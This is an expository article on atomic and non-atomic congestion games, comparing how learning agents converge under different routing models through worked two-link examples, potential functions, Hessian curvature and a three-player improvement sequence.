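# Atomic and non-atomic congestion games: when agents that learn their routes converge

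## Three routing models and what convergence means

A congestion game is a mathematical model of agents who share resources that become worse for each user as total use increases. The standard example is a road network, where the roads are the resources, drivers choose routes, and the travel time on each road increases with its traffic. The same model fits packets on communication links, freight in a logistics network and jobs queueing for machines. Each agent chooses for itself, and an equilibrium is a pattern of use in which no agent can gain by changing its choice alone.

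That definition leaves open how agents would reach an equilibrium. A commuter tries a road, compares journey times and adjusts, while everyone else is adjusting too. Research on learning in congestion games examines whether such agents settle down, where, and after how long. A familiar answer is that they settle if traffic divides finely, because finding an equilibrium then becomes a convex minimisation problem, in which a downhill search cannot get stuck at a local minimum that is not the global one. Whether this is right depends on who divides the traffic and on what "settle" means.

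### One example, three games

Two parallel links, A and B, connect one origin to one destination. The travel time on each link equals its load, so if 1.3 units of traffic use A, every unit on A has a travel time of 1.3. Total demand is 2.

In *The Price of Collusion in Series-Parallel Networks*, Bhaskar, Fleischer and Huang sort routing games by how much traffic a player controls and whether a player with a noticeable amount can split it between routes. This gives three games on the two links.

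| Model | Who chooses | A strategy | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-atomic | A continuum of drivers, 2 units in all | Each driver takes a link; together they put *a* on A and 2 − *a* on B | *a* = 1; every driver pays 1 |
| Atomic splittable | Two players of size 1 | Player *i* sends a share xᵢ over A and the rest over B | x₁ = x₂ = ½; each player pays 1 |
| Atomic unsplittable | Two players of size 1 | Player *i* takes A or B, possibly at random | One player on each link, each paying 1 (two equilibria); or both toss a fair coin, each paying 1.5 on average |

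In the non-atomic game, a driver's cost is *a* on link A and 2 − *a* on link B. One driver is too small to change either cost, so drivers leave the link with the higher cost until the two are equal. The result is a Wardrop equilibrium, a flow in which no path in use has a higher cost than any alternative. John Glen Wardrop, a British traffic researcher, stated the principle in 1952, though the Wiley Encyclopedia of Operations Research and Management Science notes that Kohl and Knight had postulated it earlier.

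A splitting player has a different calculation to make. Player 1 pays

C₁ = x₁(x₁ + x₂) + (1 − x₁)(2 − x₁ − x₂),

and the slope of this cost in x₁ is 4x₁ + 2x₂ − 3. Setting the slope to zero for both players gives x₁ = x₂ = ½ and nothing else. This is a Nash equilibrium: no player can lower its own cost by changing alone. Harks (2026), in *Monotonicity, Uniqueness and Frank-Wolfe Dynamics in Atomic Splittable Congestion Games*, gives the general form. A player's cost is its own load on each resource times that resource's cost at the total load, summed over resources. What the player equalises across the resources it uses is its marginal cost, c(total load) + (own load) × c′(total load), where c′ is the slope of the cost function. The extra term is there because traffic that a large player adds to a link slows down the traffic it already has on that link.

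Haurie and Marcotte studied players of this kind on a transport network in a 1985 article. The abstract of the working paper behind it, *On the Relationship Between Nash-Cournot and Wardrop Equilibria* (1983), associates each player with an origin and a destination. Orda, Rom and Shimkin introduced the model for communication networks in *Competitive Routing in Multiuser Communication Networks* (1993). They proved that the equilibrium on parallel links is unique under mild convexity conditions and gave a counterexample to uniqueness for general networks.

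With unsplittable players, a player alone on a link has a cost of 1, and two players sharing a link have a cost of 2 each. If player 2 takes A with probability p, player 1's expected cost is 1 + p on A and 2 − p on B. These are equal only at p = ½. At any other p, player 1 strictly prefers one link and player 2 then prefers the other, so the table's three equilibria are the only ones. Robert Rosenthal introduced this class of games in 1973. *Approximation and Convergence of Large Atomic Congestion Games* (Cominetti, Scarsini and colleagues, 2020) recounts his proof that when all players have the same weight, there is always an equilibrium in which no player randomises, because a single potential function tracks every player's gain from switching.

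### Two meanings of "splittable"

Neither "atomic" nor "splittable" alone identifies one of these three models. Traffic divides in two of them, and writers use "splittable flow" loosely for either. Cominetti (2020), in the lecture slides *Large Routing Games*, reserves "splittable" for games with a few large players. He gives fluids, sand and telecom traffic as examples, and vessels and airplanes as examples of the unsplittable case. *Learning-Augmented Coordination Mechanisms* (Christodoulou, Christoforidis and colleagues, 2026) divides congestion games only into atomic and non-atomic. It uses "atomic" to mean unsplittable, which leaves out large players who split their traffic.

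In the running example, both divisible games end with one unit on each link, so the difference between them appears only away from equilibrium. Suppose one unit of traffic is stuck on A and the other is free to respond. If the free unit is a continuum of drivers, they all take B, and both links then cost 1. If a single splitting player controls the free unit, the slope of its total cost with x₂ = 1 is zero at x₁ = ¼, so it sends a quarter of its traffic over A. The cost per unit is then 1.25 on A and 0.75 on B. A driver in that quarter, deciding alone, would switch to B. The player leaves the quarter on A because moving it would raise the cost for the larger part on B. The split costs the player 0.875 in total, compared with 1 for using B alone.

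A small change to the links also makes the equilibria differ. Suppose B has a constant delay of 2. Drivers in a continuum fill A until its delay is also 2, and their total delay is 4. Two splitting players each put only ⅔ of their traffic on A, which then has a delay of 4/3, and their total delay is 28/9, or about 3.11. Bhaskar and colleagues proved that the splitting players' equilibrium never has a higher total delay than the Wardrop equilibrium on series-parallel networks with one source and one sink, provided that delays are convex and never fall as load rises. Parallel links are the simplest networks of this kind.

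The usual claim that divisible traffic makes the problem convex and learning easy applies to the continuum. Harks notes that Wardrop equilibria minimise a potential function when costs never fall with load, whereas games with large splitting players have no potential in general, even with quadratic costs. Each player's own problem is still convex in those games, which guarantees that an equilibrium exists but does not give the players a common function that they all reduce.

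### Randomising between paths

The pair (½, ½) can describe a player who sends half of its traffic over each link, or a player who tosses a coin and sends all of its traffic over one link. Game theorists call the second, randomised choice a mixed strategy. Because its probabilities vary continuously, it is easily mistaken for dividing the traffic.

When both players toss coins, the load on A is 0, 1 or 2 with probabilities ¼, ½ and ¼. The expected load is 1, the same as when both players split evenly. But costs depend on the actual load, and half the time both players are on the same link and each has a cost of 2. The average cost is therefore 1.5 instead of 1. Cominetti and colleagues give the general version for n players of weight d/n on two identical links, where the load on a link is d/n times a binomial count.

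Player 1's expected cost when the players take A with probabilities p₁ and p₂ is

p₁(1 + p₂) + (1 − p₁)(2 − p₂),

and this exceeds the cost of splitting in the same proportions by 2p₁(1 − p₁). The excess vanishes when the player picks a link for certain and peaks at ½ for a fair coin.

The shape of the cost matters more for learning than its level. A splitting player's cost is a curve in its own share, with a single minimum for each choice the other player might make. A randomising player's expected cost is a straight line in p₁. If the opponent is even slightly more likely to choose A than B, player 1's best reply is to choose B with certainty. If the opponent is equally likely to choose either route, every p₁ has the same expected cost, so player 1 has no cost incentive to stay at ½, even though the coin-tossing equilibrium requires it.

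### Regret, coarse correlated equilibrium and exploitability

Now let the agents play the game round after round. Write ℓₜ(p) for what an agent would have paid on path p in round t, with everyone else's choices as they were. The agent's regret after T rounds is

(total cost paid over T rounds) − (smallest total of ℓ₁(p) + … + ℓ_T(p) over single paths p).

An agent has no regret, in the technical sense, if this quantity grows more slowly than T, so that regret per round tends to zero or below. The agent is compared only with the best single path kept for all rounds, so it can have no regret even if it did worse than that path in most rounds.

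If every agent has no regret, the distribution of their play over time approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria. A coarse correlated equilibrium is a joint distribution of play from which no agent gains by committing in advance to one fixed path. Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues (2026) report in *(Doubly) Exponential Lower Bounds for Follow the Regularized Leader in Potential Games* that coming within ε of this set takes on the order of 1/ε² rounds when regret over T rounds grows like √T.

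The set is large. Suppose a device sends the two unsplittable players to the same link 40% of the time and to different links otherwise, treating links A and B alike. Each player's average delay is 1.4. A player who ignored the device and always took A would have an average delay of 1.5, so the arrangement belongs to the set even though the players often share a link. It is not a Nash equilibrium, because independent choices could not produce this correlation.

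According to *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* (2026), researchers responded to a series of non-convergence results by replacing Nash equilibrium with the weaker goals of correlated and coarse correlated equilibria, or by adding randomness and memory to the learning rules. In *Routing Without Regret*, Blum, Even-Dar and Ligett asked whether play in routing games might still converge to Nash equilibrium, even though no-regret play in general games is known to miss it "in a strong sense".

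Exploitability measures distance from a Nash equilibrium as the largest expected saving that any agent could make by deviating alone. Michou, Kontalexi and Fotakis (2026), in *Last-Iterate Equilibrium Learning in Symmetric Congestion Games under Semi-Bandit Feedback*, compute it by comparing each player's expected cost with that of its best reply and taking the largest gap. It is zero exactly at a Nash equilibrium. With both unsplittable players on A it is 1, since either could move and lower its cost from 2 to 1. Regret covers a whole history of play, while exploitability depends only on a single round's strategies, and much of the confusion about convergence comes from treating results about regret as results about exploitability.

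### The learning rules

Three update rules recur in this literature. Let xₜ(p) be the weight on path p in round t and η the step size, which sets how strongly costs in one round affect behaviour in the next.

Multiplicative weights (MWU) shrinks each path's weight according to its cost and rescales:

xₜ₊₁(p) = xₜ(p) · exp(−η ℓₜ(p)) / Z,

where Z is the sum of the numerators over all paths.

Follow the regularized leader (FTRL) is a family of rules that use the whole history:

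xₜ₊₁ = the x that minimises (ℓ₁ + … + ℓₜ)·x + R(x)/η.

The regularizer R is a penalty that favours mixing. If R is the negative entropy, R(x) = Σ x(p) ln x(p), and the step size is constant, FTRL started from equal weights is MWU. As η grows to infinity, the penalty fades and FTRL becomes fictitious play, which is the best reply to everything seen so far. Anagnostides and colleagues write these formulas for agents who maximise a utility, so the signs here are the reverse of theirs.

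Projected gradient descent subtracts the latest costs and goes back to the nearest legal set of weights:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ − η ℓₜ),

where Π is the projection onto non-negative weights that sum to one.

All three models use the same formulas, but x means something different in each. For a continuum of drivers, x is the fraction of traffic on each path. For an unsplittable player, it is the probability of choosing each path. For a splitting player, it is how the player divides its traffic among the paths, and marginal costs replace ℓₜ. As written, all three rules assume that an agent learns the costs of the paths it did not take.

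Suppose an unsplittable player starts at (½, ½) with η = 0.1, and its opponent is on A, so A would cost it 2 and the other link 1. Gradient descent lowers the probability of A to 0.45, and MWU lowers it to about 0.475. The two updates differ far more when a probability is near zero. If A has probability 0.01 and its cost falls to 1 below the other link's, one gradient step raises the probability to 0.06, while MWU raises it to about 0.011. Under MWU, a path with zero weight stays at zero.

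Memory widens the gap further. Suppose A costs 2 and B costs 1 for a thousand rounds, and then the costs swap. MWU with η = 0.1 has driven the odds on A down to e⁻¹⁰⁰ and needs another thousand rounds to return to even. For nearly all of that time its strategy barely moves, although its cost per round is almost 1 higher than necessary. Gradient descent returns to even odds in ten rounds. Anagnostides and colleagues call such stalls spurious fixed points of FTRL, and observe that for gradient-type methods with a smooth regularizer, a strategy that has nearly stopped moving is nearly an equilibrium. A flat line on a plot of strategies is therefore decent evidence of near-equilibrium for those methods, but poor evidence for FTRL methods such as MWU.

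### Four claims that pass as "the agents converge"

The weakest common claim is that the time average converges, meaning that the average of the flows or strategies over all rounds so far approaches an equilibrium as the number of rounds grows. *Learning Nash Equilibria in Congestion Games* (2014) proves this for a continuum of drivers with vanishing regret, calls it convergence in the sense of Cesàro, and allows unequal weights on the rounds.

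The average flow can be an equilibrium even when the daily flows are not. If all drivers use A on odd days and B on even days, the average flow is the Wardrop equilibrium, but everyone's travel time is 2 every day. These drivers have regret, since staying on one link would have given them an average travel time of 1. Two unsplittable players can fail to converge even with zero regret. Suppose they repeat a cycle of four rounds: both on A, then player 1 on A and player 2 on B, then both on B, then player 1 on B and player 2 on A. Each player's travel times are 2, 1, 2 and 1, a total of 6, and staying on either link would also have taken 6. At the end of every cycle, their regret is zero and their average strategies match the mixed equilibrium, in which each player chooses A or B with equal probability, but exploitability is 1 in every second round.

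A stronger claim is that most rounds are near equilibrium, meaning that for any chosen distance, the share of rounds further than that from equilibrium tends to zero. *Learning Nash Equilibria in Congestion Games* calls this convergence of a dense subsequence. It follows if the average of the rounds' distances from equilibrium tends to zero, rather than just the distance of the average flow. Drivers can satisfy it without ever settling, for example if they split evenly in every round except 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, when they all take A.

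For unsplittable players, this claim does not even imply the one about averages. Suppose play repeats a block of three rounds, two with player 1 on A and player 2 on B, and one with their routes swapped. Every round is a Nash equilibrium. On average, player 1 takes A with probability ⅔ and player 2 takes A with probability ⅓, but if they randomised independently at those rates, player 1 could save 1/9 by always taking A. Michou and colleagues warn more generally that a bound on exploitability averaged over the rounds does not directly bound the exploitability of the averaged strategies. It does bound the expected exploitability of a round drawn at random. They also distinguish a best-round guarantee, which is weaker because it establishes only that some round was close to equilibrium, and the agents may not be able to tell which.

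Last-iterate convergence means that the strategies actually played approach an equilibrium and stay near it, which is what most people have in mind when they hear that agents have converged. With unsplittable players, the strategies that converge may be probabilities of choosing each route, so the choices themselves can keep changing. For example, two players who have reached the equilibrium where each picks between two routes by a fair coin flip will still choose the same route in half of all rounds on average, and the number of cars on each route will keep changing indefinitely.

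The last claim adds that the strategies get close within a number of rounds polynomial in the size of the game and the desired accuracy. Michou and colleagues prove a bound of this type for a special learning rule in games where all players have the same options. Expected exploitability in round t is at most a constant times t^(−1/3), so cutting the bound tenfold takes a thousand times as many rounds. With suitable exploration, the constant grows polynomially with the numbers of players and resources, however many paths there are.

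A convergence theorem can be of little practical use if it doesn't bound the time needed. MWU with small enough steps converges in almost every potential game, and potential games correspond to unsplittable congestion games with equal weights. Yet Anagnostides and colleagues built two-player potential games with m strategies per player in which FTRL algorithms, including MWU, need a number of rounds exponential in m log m to come within an inverse polynomial of a Nash equilibrium. In the same games, these algorithms with step sizes that shrink like 1/√t have vanishing regret from the start, and their empirical distribution of play comes within ε of the set of coarse correlated equilibria in the usual order of 1/ε² rounds.

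## Writing down the potential function and checking its curvature

The two-player games in which MWU can need exponentially many rounds all have a potential function, a single function whose gradient matches each agent's incentive to change route. Having a potential function therefore does not guarantee that agents learn quickly, and it does not determine which equilibrium they reach. Its curvature also matters, because if the function curves downwards in some directions, agents can stay near a saddle point for a long time or settle at a local minimum that is not the global minimum.

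### Adding up costs for a continuum of drivers

Let xₑ be the load on link e and cₑ the link's cost function. The Beckmann potential, which Wang, Shao and Wu (2026), in *Regularity of the Price of Anarchy in Routing Games*, trace to Beckmann, McGuire and Winsten, is

B = Σₑ ∫ cₑ(t) dt, with each integral running from 0 to xₑ.

If drivers enter the network one after another and each records the travel time on joining, B is the sum of those recorded times. When travel times rise with load, B is lower than the total travel time, because the times recorded by early drivers don't include the delay caused by later traffic.

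Moving a small amount δ of traffic from path p to path q shows why the integral is the right quantity. Each link only on q gains δ units of load, so its integral grows by about δ times its current cost. Each link only on p loses δ units, so its integral shrinks by about δ times its current cost. Links on both paths do not change. B therefore changes by about δ × (cost of q − cost of p). Equivalently, as *Topology-Aware Congestion Pricing* (2026) puts it, the derivative of B with respect to the flow on a path is the cost of that path. If some path in use costs more than an alternative, shifting traffic to the alternative lowers B, so a flow that minimises B must be a Wardrop equilibrium.

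The converse holds if cₑ never falls as load rises. The slope of its integral then never falls either, so the integral is a convex function of the link's load. Link loads are linear in path flows, and *Learning Nash Equilibria in Congestion Games* (which names this potential after Rosenthal) points out that a convex function of a linear one is convex. At a Wardrop equilibrium, no small shift of traffic lowers B to first order. Because B is convex, it never dips below its tangent, so no large shift lowers it either. The Wardrop equilibria are therefore exactly the minimisers of B, and, as *Matroids are Immune to Braess Paradox* (2015) notes, this also proves that an equilibrium exists.

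On the two links of the running example, with load *a* on A and 2 − *a* on B,

B(a) = a²/2 + (2 − a)²/2 = a² − 2a + 2.

The slope is 2a − 2, which is the travel time on A minus the travel time on B. The second derivative is 2 everywhere, and the minimum is at a = 1, where B = 1 and the total travel time is 2.

Minimising the Beckmann potential is not the same as minimising total travel time. In the variant where link B has a constant delay of 2, the potential is a²/2 + 2(2 − a). Its slope is a − 2, so it decreases until a = 2. Total travel time is a² + 2(2 − a), which is lowest at a = 1. According to Wang and colleagues, when load times delay is convex in load, the flow with the lowest total travel time minimises a Beckmann potential in which cₑ(x) + x·cₑ′(x) replaces each link's delay cₑ(x). Here the replacement is 2a on A and 2 on B, which are equal at a = 1.

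### Equilibrium link costs are unique, but flows may not be

Suppose two different flows both minimise B. Every mixture of the two is also feasible, and because B is convex, it stays at its minimum along the straight line between them. B is a sum of convex functions, one per link, so it can be constant along that line only if each function is linear along it. Each function is the integral of its link's cost, so on any link where the two flows differ, the cost is constant from one load to the other. Wang and colleagues give this argument for continuous, nondecreasing costs. *The Price of Anarchy in Routing Games* (2019) cites a different proof by Fukushima, who showed in 1984 that the equilibrium link costs are the only solution of a second, strictly convex problem.

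Equilibrium loads can vary. If both links had a constant delay of 2, every division of traffic would be an equilibrium with a travel time of 2. Strictly increasing costs make the load on each link unique, but they don't determine which drivers use which combination of links. For example, if two copies of the two-link network are joined end to end, each driver chooses one link in each half, and every link carries 1 unit at equilibrium. The drivers on A in the first half could all stay on A in the second, or they could all swap with the drivers on B, without changing any link load. Two simulations of a continuum can therefore reach equilibrium with different path flows, but their link costs should match.

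The minimum value of B is another check on the algebra, or on code that computes an equilibrium. Wang and colleagues prove that this value rises with demand at a rate equal to the equilibrium travel time. With total demand D on the two links, the minimum is D²/4 and its derivative is D/2, which gives the correct travel time of 1 at D = 2. Wang and colleagues also confirmed the identity to within 10⁻⁹ on the Sioux Falls road network, a standard test case.

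All of this assumes that every driver adds equally to congestion. If a truck slows traffic as much as two cars, moving δ units of trucks onto a link raises the integral by 2δ times the link's cost, although each truck experiences that cost only once. *Non-Potential Congestion Games with a Continuum of Players* (2026) proves that unequal contributions can leave a game without a potential. When a single positive number describes each driver's contribution, multiplying the driver's costs by that number leaves best replies unchanged and gives a game that has a potential. No single number works for a truck that counts as two cars uphill and one on the flat.

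### Counting whole agents

For unsplittable agents of equal weight, a sum takes the place of the integral. If nₑ agents use link e, Rosenthal's potential is

Φ = Σₑ [cₑ(1) + cₑ(2) + … + cₑ(nₑ)].

When an agent leaves a link that nₑ agents were using, the link's sum loses its last term, cₑ(nₑ), which was the agent's cost there. When the agent joins a link that nₑ agents are already using, the link's sum gains cₑ(nₑ + 1), which is the agent's new cost there. Links on both its old and new paths keep the same load. The change in Φ therefore equals the change in that agent's cost, and *Minimizing Rosenthal's Potential in Monotone Congestion Games* (2024) defines an exact potential by this equality.

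This derivation does not require costs to rise with load. *A Smoothed FPTAS for Equilibria in Congestion Games* (2023) applies the same potential to cost-sharing games, in which each user pays less as more join. It also recounts Rosenthal's conclusion that a profile with the lowest Φ is a pure Nash equilibrium, since an agent with a profitable switch could lower Φ further. Equal weights do matter, because when agents have unequal weights, according to *Non-Potential Congestion Games with a Continuum of Players*, a potential exists only for affine costs (a constant plus a multiple of the load) or exponential ones, and for other costs there may be no pure equilibrium.

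In the running example, Φ is 1 + 2 = 3 when both players are on the same link and 1 + 1 = 2 when they are on different links. Φ is defined only at four isolated points, one for each pair of choices, so it has no curvature. Learning rules such as MWU adjust the probabilities of these choices, so the relevant function is the average of Φ when players choose randomly and independently.

### Averaging over random choices

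Let p be the probability that player 1 takes A, and q the probability that player 2 does. Weighting the four values of Φ by their probabilities gives

3pq + 3(1 − p)(1 − q) + 2p(1 − q) + 2(1 − p)q = 2pq − p − q + 3.

The slope of the expected potential in p is 2q − 1, which is also the difference between player 1's expected costs on A and B, so the expected potential has the right gradient. This slope does not depend on p, so for a fixed q the expected potential is linear in p.

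Michou and colleagues derive the same property for any number of agents. Consider one link, write V(k) for c(1) + … + c(k), and let L be the number of other agents who use the link. If an agent uses it with probability x, the link's expected contribution to the potential is

x·E[V(1 + L)] + (1 − x)·E[V(L)].

If x is the probability that an agent takes a link and L is the number of other agents on it, the slope in x is E[V(1 + L) − V(L)] = E[c(1 + L)], the agent's average cost of taking the link. Because agents choose independently, L does not depend on x, so the second derivative in x is zero.

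This formula uses the probability of each link instead of each path. *Semi Bandit Dynamics in Congestion Games* (Panageas, Skoulakis and colleagues, 2023) uses link probabilities because the number of paths can grow exponentially with the number of links. Expected cost depends only on the link probabilities. With m links, every feasible set of link probabilities corresponds to some mixture of at most m + 1 paths.

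The second derivatives of a function form a matrix, the Hessian, whose eigenvalues give the curvature along a set of perpendicular directions. For the two players the Hessian is

[[0, 2], [2, 0]],

with eigenvalues +2 and −2. The positive one belongs to the direction in which both players shift towards the same link, and the negative one to the direction in which they shift towards different links. Starting from the coin-tossing equilibrium (½, ½), where the expected potential is 2.5, a joint shift of t towards A changes it to 2.5 + 2t². If player 1 shifts by t towards A and player 2 by t towards B, it becomes 2.5 − 2t². The equilibrium is a saddle. The two minima, each with value 2, are at the corners where the players are certain to use different links.

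Negative curvature of this kind also occurs beyond the two-link case. Suppose one agent changes its probabilities in a direction u while another changes its own in a direction v. The expected potential is linear in each agent's own probabilities, so neither change contributes curvature alone, and the curvature along the joint change comes entirely from the interaction between the two. If the second agent reverses its change, the interaction term keeps its size but switches sign, so one of the two joint changes has negative curvature unless the term is zero. The term is zero for all such changes only if no agent's shift alters what another agent would gain by switching, as when all costs are constant.

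*Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* reaches the same result from the fact that the Hessian's diagonal entries are all zero, which it calls the "Universal Zero-Trace Law". The eigenvalues of a symmetric matrix add up to the sum of its diagonal entries, here zero, so if any eigenvalue is positive, another must be negative. An equilibrium in which agents randomise is therefore a saddle of the expected potential, unless every interaction among the paths they use vanishes at that point.

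For affine costs with slope β, Michou and colleagues give the Hessian of a single link with n agents as a matrix with zeros on the diagonal and β everywhere else. One eigenvalue is (n − 1)β, for changes that shift every agent's probability of using the link by the same amount. The other n − 1 eigenvalues are −β, for changes that make some agents more likely to use the link and others less, while keeping the expected load the same. With 100 agents, the link's potential curves upwards in one direction and downwards in 99, though the downward curvature is much weaker.

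These directions are easy to miss. If both players in the running example use the same probability p, the expected potential is 2p² − 2p + 3, a convex curve with its minimum at ½. Michou and colleagues prove that the potential is strongly convex (curved upwards by at least a fixed amount) on such symmetric profiles whenever costs strictly increase and all agents have the same options. Their learning rule adds a penalty for disagreement to keep agents near these profiles. A simulation that starts identical agents at identical probabilities and updates them with exact expected costs stays on this curve, so it will appear to find a minimum where the potential has a saddle point.

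Pure equilibria can also be in unexpected places. In a three-player game that *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* analyses, each of six resources costs its load, and each player chooses between a set of two resources and a set of three. When all players use the larger sets, each pays 5, and a player who switches alone still pays 5. This is a Nash equilibrium, although everyone would pay only 2 if they all used the smaller sets. If qᵢ is player i's probability of choosing the smaller set, the expected potential works out at

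12 − 2(q₁q₂ + q₁q₃ + q₂q₃).

The bad equilibrium is at q = (0, 0, 0), the highest point of the potential. The example depends on exact indifference, and the paper calls it degenerate. But it does show that equilibria and minimisers of the potential, which coincide for a continuum of agents, need not coincide here. Every minimiser of Rosenthal's potential is an equilibrium, but an equilibrium may be a saddle point or even a maximum.

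### How splitting players fill in the diagonal

A splitting player responds to marginal cost. For affine costs cₑ(x) = αₑ + βₑx, player i's marginal cost on link e is αₑ + βₑXₑ + βₑxᵢₑ, where Xₑ is the total load and xᵢₑ the player's own. A function with exactly these derivatives is

P = Σₑ [αₑXₑ + ½βₑ(Xₑ² + Σᵢ xᵢₑ²)].

The potential exists because the players affect each other equally. One more unit from player j raises player i's marginal cost by βₑ, and one more unit from player i raises player j's by the same amount. These cross-effects generally differ when costs are curved, which explains Harks's observation that a potential does not exist in general. They also differ if the players have different cost functions for the same link. *Complexity and Parametric Computation of Equilibria in Atomic Splittable Congestion Games* (2018) therefore limits the affine result, which it credits to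 Cominetti and co-authors, to costs that are the same for every player.

For the two splitting players on links A and B, the formula gives

P = 2x₁² + 2x₂² + 2x₁x₂ − 3x₁ − 3x₂ + 3.

The slope of P in x₁ is 4x₁ + 2x₂ − 3, the same as the slope of player 1's own cost. The Hessian is [[4, 2], [2, 4]], with eigenvalues 6 and 2. Both are positive, so P is strictly convex and has a single minimum at (½, ½).

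We can include the continuum in the same comparison if we split its drivers into two groups of size 1, with shares x₁ and x₂ on link A. Substituting a = x₁ + x₂ into the Beckmann potential gives the last Hessian needed.

| Model | Potential | Hessian | Eigenvalue, both shift the same way | Eigenvalue, they shift opposite ways | Minima |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuum, in two groups | (x₁ + x₂)² − 2(x₁ + x₂) + 2 | [[2, 2], [2, 2]] | 4 | 0 | Every point with x₁ + x₂ = 1 |
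| Two splitting players | 2x₁² + 2x₂² + 2x₁x₂ − 3x₁ − 3x₂ + 3 | [[4, 2], [2, 4]] | 6 | 2 | (½, ½) |
| Two unsplittable players | 2pq − p − q + 3 | [[0, 2], [2, 0]] | 2 | −2 | (1, 0) and (0, 1) |

The off-diagonal entries are 2 in all three models. When the other player or group moves traffic from B to A, A becomes slower and B faster, and the difference between their travel times changes by 2 per unit moved. Only the diagonal entries, which measure the effect of a player's or group's own shift, vary across the models.

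In the continuum, a group's own shift also changes the cost difference by 2, because its drivers share the road with one another. The potential function is therefore flat when the two groups trade places, since only the total traffic on each link matters. A splitting player's own shift has a second effect of equal size. The more traffic the player already has on a link, the more of its own traffic it slows by adding another unit there. This raises the diagonal entry to 4, so the function curves upward even when the players shift in opposite directions. For an unsplittable player, the diagonal entry is zero because changing its probability of taking A does not alter the cost it would face on either link.

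The potentials for splitting and unsplittable players agree at the four corners, where nobody splits or randomises. Elsewhere, at the same proportions, the unsplittable potential is higher by 2p(1 − p) + 2q(1 − q). Each term is one player's excess cost of randomising, derived earlier. Its second derivative is −4, which cancels that player's diagonal entry in the Hessian of the splitting potential. Randomising and splitting can therefore produce the same average loads but potentials with different curvature.

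With affine costs and any number of players, a link with slope β adds β(J + I) to the Hessian in the splitting model and β(J − I) in the unsplittable model, where J is the all-ones matrix and I is the identity matrix. Harks gives the first matrix, and Michou and colleagues give the second. With n splitting players, the first matrix has one eigenvalue equal to (n + 1)β, and the other n − 1 equal β.

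When splitting players all have the same demand, origin and destination, there is also a convex problem that uses only total loads. Cominetti, Correa and Stier-Moses (2009), in *The Impact of Oligopolistic Competition in Networks*, show that K such players reach the equilibrium whose total flow minimises

total travel time + (K − 1) × Beckmann potential.

For K = 1, this is the problem of a single company minimising its total delay. As K grows, the Beckmann term dominates and the solution approaches the Wardrop equilibrium. In the variant with a constant delay of 2 on link B and a demand of 2 divided equally among K players, the function to minimise is ½(K + 1)a² − 2Ka plus a constant, so the load a on link A is 2K/(K + 1). The load is 1 for one player, 4/3 for two (⅔ each, as calculated earlier) and close to 2 for many.

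### What convexity provides

A convex potential has no saddle points, and any point where no small feasible change lowers it is a global minimum. For non-atomic games, *Learning Nash Equilibria in Congestion Games* concludes that an equilibrium can be computed in time polynomial in the size of the problem.

A small change to the running example shows what can happen without convexity. The two players now start from different places, so player 1 needs an access road to reach A and player 2 needs one to reach B. Each access road adds a fixed delay of 0.4. The expected potential for unsplittable players becomes 2pq − 0.6p − 1.4q + 3.4. If player 1 takes B and player 2 takes A, neither uses an access road, each has a delay of 1, and the potential is 2. If they swap links, each has a delay of 1.4 and the potential is 2.8. Yet neither would switch back alone, since sharing a link would give that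 player a delay of 2. The worse arrangement is therefore a local minimum, and small downhill steps that start near it end there.

With a continuum of drivers at each starting point, that arrangement is not an equilibrium. Both links have a delay of 1, so every driver would save 0.4 by avoiding the access road. Only the better arrangement minimises the Beckmann potential. Two players who can split their traffic also have a single equilibrium, in which player 1 sends 0.3 of its traffic over A and player 2 sends 0.7.

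Convexity also makes it possible to judge how far play is from equilibrium without knowing where the equilibrium is. Suppose the curvature of the potential is at least m > 0 in every feasible direction. Walk in a straight line from the minimum x\* to the current point x. The slope along the line is at least zero at the start and rises by at least m per unit of distance, so at x it is at least m times the distance covered. It cannot be larger than the length of the gradient at x, and therefore

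distance from x to x\* ≤ (length of the gradient at x) / m.

For the two splitting players, m = 2. At (0.6, 0.4) the gradient is (0.2, −0.2), with length 0.283, so the equilibrium is at most 0.141 away. In this case, the bound equals the exact distance. Harks states the underlying inequality directly for marginal costs, without requiring a potential.

If the potential B is flat in some directions, m is zero and the bound gives no information about the flows. In the continuum, we can still bound the value of B. Because B lies above its tangents, it exceeds its minimum by at most the total excess travel time, which is the difference between the travel time on the path in use and on the currently fastest path, summed over all traffic. With 1.2 units on path A and 0.8 on path B, drivers on A travel 0.4 longer than necessary, so the total excess is 0.48, while the potential is only 0.04 above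 its minimum. The bound is loose here, but it can be computed from observed loads and travel times alone, and it is zero exactly at a Wardrop equilibrium.

For unsplittable agents, *Polynomial Convergence of Bandit No-Regret Dynamics in Congestion Games* (2024) describes the expected potential as smooth but not convex. It proves that an approximately stationary point, where no feasible small change lowers the potential much, is an approximate mixed Nash equilibrium. The approximation error grows at most polynomially with the numbers of agents and resources. Such a point can still be far from a minimum. At p = 0.51 and q = 0.49 in the original two-link game, each player could save less than 0.01 by deviating, but the nearest minimum is about 0.69 away.

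## Indivisible agents that change route one at a time

Agents who never randomise stay at the corners of the expected potential, where it equals Rosenthal's potential Φ. Suppose they also take turns, and an agent switches route only if the switch lowers its own cost. Each switch then lowers Φ by exactly the amount the agent saves. Agents can never return to a profile they have left, because Φ would have to rise. There are finitely many profiles, so the switching must stop, and it can stop only at a pure Nash equilibrium, where no agent can lower its cost by switching alone. Game theorists call this the finite improvement property. It holds whichever agent moves next, and whether or not that agent picks its best alternative. However, two agents who switch at the same moment can raise Φ.

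### An improvement sequence with numbers

*The Complexity of Pure Nash Equilibria* (Fabrikant, Papadimitriou and Talwar, 2004) describes a small network in which players A, B and C each travel from S to T, with X and Y as intermediate nodes. The delay on each link depends on how many players use it.

| Link | One user | Two users | Three users |
|---|---|---|---|
| S to X | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| S to Y | 4 | 6 | 7 |
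| X to Y | 1 | 2 | 8 |
| X to T | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Y to T | 1 | 5 | 6 |

At the start A takes SXYT, B takes SXT and C takes SYT.

| Move | Cost to A | Cost to B | Cost to C | Φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 9 | 5 | 9 | 18 |
| C switches to SXT | 7 | 8 | 8 | 17 |
| A switches to SYT | 5 | 6 | 6 | 15 |

C saves 1 and A saves 2, and Φ falls by the same amounts. After the second switch, any further switch would raise the cost of the player who made it, so this is an equilibrium. B never moves, but its cost ends up at 6 instead of 5. C's switch leaves the players' total cost at 23, because B loses as much as A and C gain. Fabrikant and colleagues remark that Φ has no interpretation as social welfare.

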